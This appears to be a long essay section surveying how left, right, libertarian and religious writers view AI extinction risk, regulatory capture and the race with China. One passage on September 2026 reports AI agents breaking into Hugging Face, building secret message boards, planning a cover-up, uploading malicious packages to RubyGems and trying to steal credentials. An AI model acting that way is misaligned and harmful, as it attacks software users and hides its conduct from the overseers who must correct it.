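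Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* responded to statements by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 that AI might kill everybody. Coxon had resigned, but most people in the industry who say such things keep building AI. The essay explains this by arguing that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and ask only how to build it, not whether to. A writer in Undark compares people who build AI and warn about it to Dr Frankenstein holding the pitchfork, and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with the harms they are causing.

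Even people who take the risk seriously understand the suspicion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Transformer that when company heads say their technology might destroy the world and then build it, someone new to the subject will think they either are psychopaths or don't really believe what they say.

The best evidence that the warnings are a sales method would be internal documents that discuss using fear to sell. Without such documents, the claim would still predict that warnings bring in money and stop when they begin to cost money. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, suggests the warnings may be hype, but acknowledges that AI stocks fell while the executives were giving them. A few bad days on the stock market don't prove much, but they are some evidence against the claim.

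Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, they add, OpenAI employees complained to the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to AI's risks. A company that wanted to spread fear would have little need for such agreements. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT probably explains both the investment and the alarm.

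The advertising claim also doesn't explain why Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton gave their warnings, though it could explain why a chief executive repeats them. Joy and Bostrom gave theirs years before companies were selling chatbots, and Hinton left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, argues that AI companies promote fear to obtain rules that shut out competitors, a strategy known as regulatory capture. He and the left-wing critics both see a marketing trick, but Sacks thinks the companies want regulation, while many on the left think they want to avoid it. Both could be partly right if a company wanted weak national rules instead of strong ones. More often the two accounts conflict, and the critics rarely say what evidence would decide between them.

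All of this is an argument from motive, which tries to discredit a claim by pointing to the interests or psychology of the people who make it. It gives people a good reason not to rely on executives as witnesses, but it can't establish that the danger is imaginary, because a claim can serve an executive's interests and still be true. Defector's version, about inevitability, holds up better than the claim about share prices, because an executive who asks for a slowdown still assumes that somebody will eventually build the technology. But it doesn't fit MIRI, which wants governments to forbid anyone to build it.

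### The TESCREAL charge

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to where the idea comes from. Their paper in the journal First Monday, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces on the website of Gebru's research institute, argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task) has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. "TESCREAL" stands for seven movements or beliefs:

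- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and becoming or creating "posthuman" minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- rationalism, in the sense of the rationalist community
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

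According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the historical argument has two stages. Eugenicists who followed Francis Galton tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. After the genetic advances of the 1990s, others hoped to improve people through engineering within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the seven beliefs in this later wave. They trace the beliefs back through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and point to overlapping membership, a preoccupation with IQ, and expectations of either paradise or doom. They also track funding from billionaires such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz.

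The most persuasive part of the paper is its engineering argument. An engineer can test a bridge or a spell-checker because she knows what it is for. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres consider the whole goal unsafe, whatever anyone believes about extinction. In their account, a company that presents this goal as a safety problem can call itself humanity's protector while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. They told TIME that such ideologies also make followers more willing to tolerate inequality and poverty for a slightly better chance of a good outcome.

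To confirm the ancestry, a historian would have to show that today's believers took ideas from the eugenicists, not just that both groups admired intelligence. Confirming that the ideology drives the companies would require evidence that they would have chosen narrower goals without it. Such evidence is hard to get because a machine that can do any job is an attractive product anyway. Statements by certain builders give the charge some support. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession" by machines, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". But these men are on the opposite side from people who want to prevent extinction. Torres replies that the two sides' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

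Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of that. The article appeared in Asterisk, which has its roots in effective altruism and so is sympathetic to the people being criticized. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks delay kills people, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everybody who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held them all. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that critics of artificial general intelligence, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

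Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Someone who believes that AI may drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. In Brennan's words, "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This goes slightly too far, because a person who gives enormous weight to future generations should act on smaller probabilities than other people would. But if the risk is more than 10% within a decade, as Hubinger estimates, concern for people now alive is enough reason to worry about AI.

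Torres also expects disaster if technology keeps developing at its present rate, calling a global catastrophe "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Someone can therefore believe everything in the TESCREAL paper and still think advanced AI could end humanity.

### The socialist case for taking extinction seriously

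The journalist Garrison Lovely presented that combination of views to socialist readers in early 2024 in his essay "Can Humanity Survive AI?", which he introduces in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, on his site Obsolete. He worked on the essay for five months and spoke with about three dozen people, including Yoshua Bengio, Yudkowsky and several prominent ethics researchers. He concluded that the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who fear present harms hides a more important division, between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more humane.

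Lovely's argument starts from labour. An obedient machine that could do any job would be an ideal employee for a company's owner, since it needs no wages or rest and can't join a union. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build one, and any company that slows down to be careful loses ground to its competitors. Lovely also doubts that people could simply unplug a dangerous system, because by the time it is capable enough to be dangerous it will probably be worth a fortune. He thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. Left-wing friends had told him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He did not find this reassuring, for much the same reason that Chiang's comparison of AI with corporations supports Bostrom.

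One objection is that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without any shareholders, and its safety record was poor. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build such AI systems. Lovely answers that a government has to weigh stability and popular support against growth and military advantage, while a firm can pass the risk on to everybody else. That is plausible for an ordinary government in peacetime, but less so for two governments that each think the other is about to build them first.

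The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), written by veterans of social justice movements, makes the case from corporate power without Lovely's economics. It argues that AI could worsen war, surveillance, inequality and authoritarian government. Nobody elected the companies racing to build superintelligence, and those companies admit that they do not fully understand what they are making. The article argues that the public has an opening because the largest models need data centres, which require land, permits, water and a great deal of electricity. It calls for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards.

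They also ask readers to imagine an AI that perfectly obeys a dictator or a profit-seeking corporation. Many AI safety researchers would count reliable obedience as progress. For the left, it would solve only half the problem, and some people would say it makes the other half worse.

Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* shares much of its wording with The Progressive's article, so the two are probably not independent, but it does record how its author, a lifelong activist, changed his mind. He had thought of AI as a secondary issue. His wife had worked on its dangers for years, including the possibility of extinction, and he writes that he understood them "in the abstract". The break-in at Hugging Face made them concrete for him.

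### Sanders changes his emphasis

In 2025 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. That autumn, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders noted an "amazing lack of political discourse" about AI. Sanders wrote in The Guardian that Congress was discussing AI far too little, and by early 2026 Transformer was describing him as "suddenly frantic", unlike most of the left.

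He has since moved from asking for discussion to asking for limits. The Progressive quotes him comparing AI to "a runaway train with no brakes", built by very rich people who admit they don't know where it is going. He wants common safety standards, talks with other countries instead of an arms race with China, and a treaty to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence. Governments have used treaties to limit nuclear weapons, and his call for one suggests that he sees AI as more dangerous than autocomplete.

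Sanders was already alarmed months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it did not convert him. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on AI regulation, offers another explanation for why politicians moved before intellectuals did. He says that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do, and he doesn't hear them dismiss it. Magazine writers have less contact with voters and more with academics, many of whom share Bender's view.

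In August 2026 a writer for ZNetwork noted that Sanders had taken up AI as an issue, but guessed that most leftists were still sceptical of AI's critics and not very interested.

### September 2026

On 14 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, two left-wing publications ran opposing articles on existential risk. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In The Intercept, Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms.

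Futrelle reasons that someone who sees one cockroach in an apartment should expect more. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported intrusions by their own agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry use. Outside researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to it and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". Futrelle relies most on the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which described some 1,200 agents that had built secret message boards and planned a cover-up. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her percentage is an impression rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how much more a takeover would require.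 Futrelle admits that the agents did not show superhuman intelligence.

Lennard is more interested in the executives than in the agents. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and demanding bans on AI in classrooms. She declines to guess whether the executives believe what they say, because their words are useful to them either way. This is a reasonable way to treat a chief executive's speech, but it doesn't address Futrelle's best evidence, the tens of thousands of messages the agents left, which a theory about Altman's motives cannot explain. The incidents Futrelle cites also don't answer Lennard's complaint about data centres.

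The Nation also published the essay about Lavender, which makes nearly the opposite argument to Futrelle's. The Nation quotes Richard Seymour's warning in Jacobin that attributing human powers to machinery is "always a political act", because it hides the human purposes behind any technology. Jacobin had earlier put Lovely's essay on its cover. Two of the best-known magazines of the American left have therefore each printed both views, so neither gave its loyal readers a single position to adopt as the left's.

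Several others published their views at around the same time.

| Writer or outlet | Could AI end humanity? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Futrelle | A serious possibility | Agents that escape control, and weak regulation |
| The Progressive | Takes loss of control seriously | Companies that answer to nobody |
| Cook | Possible | Billionaires |
| Hedges | Repeats the warnings | The owners of the technology |
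| Lennard | Sets the question aside | Harms that AI already causes |
| The Nation, on Lavender | Treats it as speculation | AI that obeys its owners |
| Defector | Finds it laughable for present systems | An industry that wants AI to seem inevitable |

Nobody in the table trusts the companies, so political outlook can't explain why they disagree about extinction. What they think AI can do explains it better. The line "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", from Defector's essay, is a popular version of Bender's view, while Futrelle has read the agents' messages and no longer thinks of the agents as autocorrect.

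Some writers accept that people could lose control of AI but see the capitalists behind it as the main danger. Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, expects a superintelligence to have about as much regard for people as people have for ants, but he writes in his full title that "dumb billionaires" are already killing us. The introduction to *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Hedges's interview with the historian Jill Lepore, identifies the "military-contracting capitalists" behind the technology as the greatest risk. For these writers, a company that learned to control its AI perfectly would still have far too much power.

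## The right and religious writers: progress, nation and human dignity

Left-wing writers disagree about extinction but share a distrust of AI companies, while the American right is divided on both. Its technology investors want companies to build AI quickly under few rules and mostly regard the warnings as exaggerated. Its populists believe the warnings and distrust the investors. Both groups have supported Donald Trump, who has sided with the investors on this question.

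### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen made the investors' best-known statement in June 2023. He describes AI as something people own and control like any other technology, not as killer robots that "spring to life" (Andreessen, 2023). Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarises his argument that evolution shaped living things to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code. Because AI isn't alive, he reasons, it doesn't want anything, and the fear that it will kill us is a "category error".

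Andreessen rejects the step about goals, but his objection has the same weakness as John Searle's, because a machine can do harm without wanting anything. He makes a better argument in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World* when he asks what hypothesis the worriers are testing and what result would prove them wrong. He then says their position is so extreme that he will also question their motives. He calls those who sincerely spread the panic "Baptists" and those who take advantage of it "Bootleggers" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

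He made his moral argument that October in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". A columnist in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. Even if no one is trying to slow medical AI, a pause on the largest models would probably delay some treatments, because companies use the same general models for medicine and for everything else.

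Some rough arithmetic helps with the second question. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would soon prevent a quarter of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 15 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. Andreessen puts that chance at roughly zero, so in his view delay only adds deaths. Somebody who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would need the delay to remove only a small fraction of the risk. Whether delay would save lives overall therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous AI is.

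### Thiel and world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is unusual in this group because he doesn't dismiss the danger. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are real. He objects to the usual solution people propose for all of them, a world government, which for AI would mean controlling every computer on earth. Thiel, who puts this in Christian terms, imagines an Antichrist who would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He also thinks that technological progress has stalled for decades, and that a frightened world would make the stagnation permanent.

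Thiel is objecting to a demand that people have actually made. Nick Bostrom wanted a worldwide collaboration to develop AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban that governments would enforce. But treaties on nuclear weapons have brought inspectors without bringing a world government. Inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings if dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, but if it eventually runs on ordinary computers, they would need something much closer to the surveillance Thiel describes. His argument, like Virginia Postrel's attack on Bill Joy, is about the harm the remedy would do, so a person could accept all of it and still think that AI may kill everyone.

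### Sacks on panic and "committed leftists"

David Sacks was the White House's AI "czar" until May 2026 and still co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers. He has made at least three arguments, which deserve different answers.

The most substantial argument is about competition. Today Headline's *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* reports Sacks's statement that the predictions of doom had assumed one model would suddenly improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the top models clustered around similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other. He added that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, so no single company or AI could dominate. This is a fair point against the scenario of one runaway machine, but it is weaker against the danger from many capable systems at once, because rival companies can all make the same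 mistake. Competition also makes it harder for any of them to slow down and check, as Garrison Lovely argued from the left.

The second argument is political. John Herrman's New York magazine column, partly preserved as QOSHE's *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), describes Sacks as grouping Dario Amodei with the "committed leftists" and "doomers" who obstruct AI or try to shape it ideologically. Some facts support the charge. Amodei has donated to liberal causes and criticised Trump, and according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks pointed out that AI staff from Joe Biden's administration went to work for Anthropic. But the charge cannot explain why Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, or why Bannon is alarmed. Herrman thought American politics was forcing an old argument among researchers and technologists into partisan terms that didn't fit. He noted that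 the supposedly liberal and supposedly Trumpist companies behave much alike, raising as much money as they can and racing each other.

Sacks's third argument is that Amodei's conduct contradicts his warnings. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that in September 2026 he said "It doesn't make sense to me" that someone who thinks this technology will end humanity should run a company that builds it. Many people who fear AI say the same. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes his advice to Amodei: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." If that advice applied to every company, it would be MIRI's policy. Sacks doesn't go that far because he thinks the risks are manageable and that Amodei should make way for someone who can manage them.

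He has never quite denied that people could lose control of AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2025 that the worry was legitimate but that companies had hyped it far beyond the evidence. In remarks that circulated on 1 December 2026, he said his "biggest worry" was a company that trained a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject its creators' instructions. He blames Anthropic's choices for this rather than the technology, but if he thinks training could produce such a machine, he has accepted a good deal of the step about goals.

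### Trump's "hoax"

Trump went further than his adviser. In posts around 14 September 2026, he called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy", named himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump phoned the investors' All-In Summit in Los Angeles the same day and told the audience over a speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over." Basu thinks AI suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly because it offers a race with China, huge construction projects, a rising stock market and a class of experts telling him no.

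Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. His supporters can tell from this which side to take, but it gives them no reason to think AI is safe. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, tried to give them one. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he said the hoax is the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years. Johnson is denying much less than Trump did, since even Hubinger may expect most people to be alive in 2036.

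Some conservatives disliked the word "hoax". PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) calls it unhelpful and asks for caution where prudence requires it. It compares AI with steamboats, whose accidents on the Mississippi killed thousands before Congress passed a safety law in 1852. The comparison is sensible for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, after which people can still pass laws, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from the disaster.

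The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points to the millions of dollars Trump has spent on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies. This is another argument from motive, and it counts against his reassurances just as Anthropic's interests count against its warnings.

### The race with China

Trump, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all argue that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Huang told Trump that the predictions of catastrophe were "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race". That is a reason to hope the predictions are wrong, but it doesn't show that they are. Sacks argues more carefully that China will carry on if America alone stops. His claim has some support, since Beijing had just dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings.

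Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and a conservative, gives the most direct reply. He says the two countries are racing off a cliff, since the winner would lose control of its own AI. Once both governments saw this, he argues, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban.

Both arguments are partly right. Suppose a government expects a gain G from building superintelligence first, but also a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost it L. If its rival has really stopped, it does better by building when

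(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the loss is nine times the gain, the temptation to cheat on a ban disappears only when the chance of doom rises above 10%. Miller puts that chance well over 50%, so he sees no temptation. A government that puts it at 3% would be strongly tempted, and might sign a ban and then break it. But if the rival has not stopped, one country's restraint leaves much of the danger in place and also gives up the gain. The China argument is therefore strong against a pause by America alone, but much weaker against a treaty that both sides can verify. The people who make the argument seldom discuss such a treaty.

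Bannon also wants to beat China, but he draws a different conclusion. He mocks the idea that anyone who isn't an accelerationist must be pro-Chinese. In The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*, he calls for America to cut China off from advanced chips, bar Chinese citizens from American AI laboratories and keep Chinese companies out of American capital markets. He compares this to the containment of the Soviet Union. The plan makes some sense for somebody who says "We need time", because a country with a longer lead can be more careful, but it would also make a treaty harder to negotiate.

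### Bannon, Miller and the things a machine could ruin

Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, now hosts the "War Room" podcast. Sacks says the AI companies exaggerate the danger, while Bannon says they hid it. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes a statement in which Bannon says the "oligarchs" have had to admit that they lied about the dangers of unrestrained acceleration and "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy". Amodei partly agrees. He told CBS that the industry lied about whether the technology had risks.

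At a Washington assembly in September 2026, Bannon said AI could be "a great technology" but that he would not give its makers "carte blanche", according to Scripps News. He expects them to ask taxpayers for bailouts while they keep the profits. He wants to press Trump to act by executive order rather than wait for Congress, though Trump regards the danger as a hoax.

Miller made a fuller case in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference, which about 1,200 people attended, including staff from Trump's administration. He began with extinction, but he had noticed that many people seem oddly unmoved by it, so he spent most of his talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if it went well.

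He argued that conservatives who oppose mass immigration should also object to billions of artificial minds that would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He said new jobs would not help, because the machines would learn those faster than people. Families would live on government payments, which would depend on AI companies' willingness to keep paying tax. Husbands would stop being breadwinners, and children would become economic wards of the state. AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, and AI companions would make human partners seem disappointing.

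Andreessen's view is very different. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that in May 2026 he praised AI workers on Joe Rogan's podcast because they never get sick and never file "HR complaints". He also predicts a jobs boom. Miller and Andreessen both expect machines to do much human work, but they disagree about whether work is mainly a cost to employers or part of a decent life.

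Miller wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence and people to treat its builders as traitors. He tailored this message to his audience. He told the conference that superintelligence was a false god, but he describes himself as an agnostic who spent decades as an atheist, and he doesn't oppose genetic screening of embryos. He is sincere, however, in opposing the replacement of humans with machines. The talk shows that a speaker can present the danger as a threat to faith, family and nation without changing the underlying argument, though it doesn't show how many listeners he persuaded.

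### Does a cartel mean there is no danger?

Sacks and Bannon both accuse the AI companies of wanting to shut out competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Bannon says the companies are using a crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". Sacks treats this motive as a reason to doubt the danger, while Bannon believes the danger is real too.

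Bannon's position is consistent because capture and danger are logically independent. People hold or describe all four combinations of the two.

| | Companies want rules that shut out rivals | Companies do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is serious** | Bannon | Anthropic's founders, by their own account |
| **The danger is exaggerated** | Sacks | Andreessen's "Baptists", if he is right about them |

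Andreessen's metaphor of Baptists and bootleggers comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who devised it in the 1980s to explain why bans on Sunday alcohol sales lasted. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them. Even in that case, the bootleggers' profits were not evidence about whether drink ruins lives.

Capture affects how much weight to give the companies' warnings. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks the companies are three times as likely to issue warnings if the danger is real as if it isn't. Their warnings should raise her estimate to 25%. If she then learns that they would have issued them whether or not the danger was real, she should return to 10%, but she has no reason to go lower. She also has no reason to discount warnings from people with no commercial interest in AI.

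Whether the companies really are seeking capture is a factual question, and lobbying records could help to answer it. Evidence for it would include:

- drafts in which a company asks for licences or approvals that it could easily obtain and its rivals could not
- lobbying against exemptions for start-ups or open models
- public support for strict rules, combined with private efforts to weaken the parts that would bind the company itself
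- internal forecasts of the market share a rule would win

The best-documented case is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Rules usually hurt start-ups through fixed costs. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but 1% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. According to Newsio (2025), however, SB 53 contained exemptions for companies earning less than $500 million a year, so it is poor evidence of a plot against small competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says such thresholds protect start-ups.

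Sacks has a stronger case against the federal oversight that Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed in 2026. He says it would require government-supervised testing and approval before release, and he calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Approval regimes can protect established firms, but Anthropic's own models would need approval too. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erickson argues more specifically that Anthropic wants Washington to stop its rivals from advancing before Meta's open models catch up. This is at least plausible, because a developer can't recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so a strict safety rule might forbid open models altogether. Confirming the claim would require evidence that Anthropic has asked for such a rule.

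Other writers look at who funds the groups that warn about AI. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, notes that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2025, a fund associated with him recommended grants of $516,000 for Encode AI, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, all of which campaign or write about AI's dangers. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anybody's posts. The grants are a good reason to ask how independent these groups are from Anthropic's early investors. They do not show that Tallinn expects the groups to make Anthropic richer, and a slowdown in AI development might well make it poorer.

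The companies' treatment of their staff counts against the capture theory and against the claim that the warnings are advertising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that current employees face pressure not to discuss existential risk, especially at Anthropic. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as evidence of a conspiracy, but it is also a good objection to Sacks. Both men can be right only if weak rules would enrich the companies and strong ones would ruin them, in which case what matters is which rules the companies are asking for.

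In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), who has covered technology companies for years, concludes that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He is probably right, but sincere people can still capture regulation by writing rules that happen to suit them, and they may find it easier than cynics to believe that the rules are good for everyone.

Some conservatives want to avoid the problem by writing no new rules. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) proposes enforcing existing laws against fraud, price fixing and discrimination. Those laws would cover many of the harms that worry the AI ethics community, but they mostly work by punishing people after the harm is done, so they would be little use against extinction.

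### Religious writers

Many religious writers on AI do not belong to the right, and Pope Leo XIV is the most prominent of them. Days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". He took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the industrial revolution. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his first encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The new encyclical concerns "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI.

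Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) describes the letter as criticizing the power of large technology companies and warning that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human. An American left-winger could agree with most of that list, but Leo's reasons begin with the belief that God gave every person a dignity that doesn't depend on being useful or clever. A machine that outperformed people at everything would not take away that dignity, but a society that valued people only for their output might forget it. Leo could therefore object even to a superintelligence that killed nobody and obeyed every instruction.

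The Vatican has listened to the people who build these systems. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops, says that church leaders have met Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade, and that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke when the Vatican presented the encyclical. But when Leo urged AI developers in November 2025 to cultivate moral discernment, Andreessen posted a mocking meme in response and later deleted it.

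*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, says autonomous weapons pose an "existential risk" because they could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It treats superintelligence more briefly, as a possibility that some people fear and others welcome. The route to disaster it takes most seriously is war, in which humans choose to build machines that kill. Most of the note is about work, education, relationships and truth. It also warns that people may come to worship what they have made and become enslaved to it.

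American evangelicals have given at least two answers. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), from the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, says that Christians need not fear the future, because nothing people create can defeat God's plan or replace humanity as the bearer of his image. Someone who believes this can conclude that machines won't cause human extinction. But the doctrine guarantees only that God's plan will survive. It doesn't rule out AI killing a billion people, just as it didn't rule out the plagues and world wars that Christians who hold it have lived through.

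In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, took a more worried view in an open letter to Trump. They supported his wish to win the AI race and wanted powerful tools that could cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They accepted both the investors' ambition and the safety community's main fear, and asked the president to pursue the tools without building the machines.

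Paul Kingsnorth is an English writer who came to Orthodox Christianity from the environmental movement, and his fear of AI hardly depends on the four steps. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he presents AI as the latest stage of a long effort to replace nature, tradition and God with technology, and he has wondered whether something spiritual and malign is arriving through it. Erickson uses religious language to reach the opposite conclusion, calling AI "a math equation, not a god". Kingsnorth would agree that AI isn't a god, but he fears that people will treat it as one.

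## The quarrel among liberals, libertarians and rationalists

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander disagree about AI existential risk even though they share most of the loyalties that divide others in this debate. Both are secular and broadly liberal, and both want evidence to settle arguments. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) says they agree on almost everything. So party or religion can hardly explain their quarrel. Much of it concerns what machines will be able to do, although by autumn 2026 they were also arguing about each other's manners.

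### From *Enlightenment Now* to the open letters

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a defence of reason and progress, Pinker argued that people can worry about only so many things, and that robots taking over shouldn't be one of them. This is close to the distraction argument that many left-wing critics make, though Pinker has little else in common with them.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, answered Pinker's questions about entropy and information while Pinker was writing *Enlightenment Now*. In *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson jokes that the worst factual error is the misspelling of his surname in the preface. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a more serious disagreement, a round of emails in 2022 about whether larger versions of GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that humans do.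 Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were struck more by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were struck more by its abilities.

Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as counting the trophies on a table after somebody adds one. Alexander says that he predicted later versions would stop making such mistakes, and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 did the sums easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Later models could make that inference too.

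New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blog post by a reader who sympathises with Pinker, suggests that Pinker's scepticism comes from the years he spent working out the mental mechanisms behind regular and irregular verbs. Someone with that training will naturally ask which mechanism is supposed to give a machine its enormous powers, and won't accept "more intelligence" as an answer.

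Aaronson lost patience with predictions of what AI could never do, and in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he mocks colleagues who insist that it still needs some breakthrough in "symbol-grounding" or "semantics" before anyone has to worry. He agreed with Alexander about the technology's progress but did not share all of his fear.

On 20 September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in the magazine Quillette and listed his arguments instead. Alexander answered on 6 October. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) followed on 23 November.

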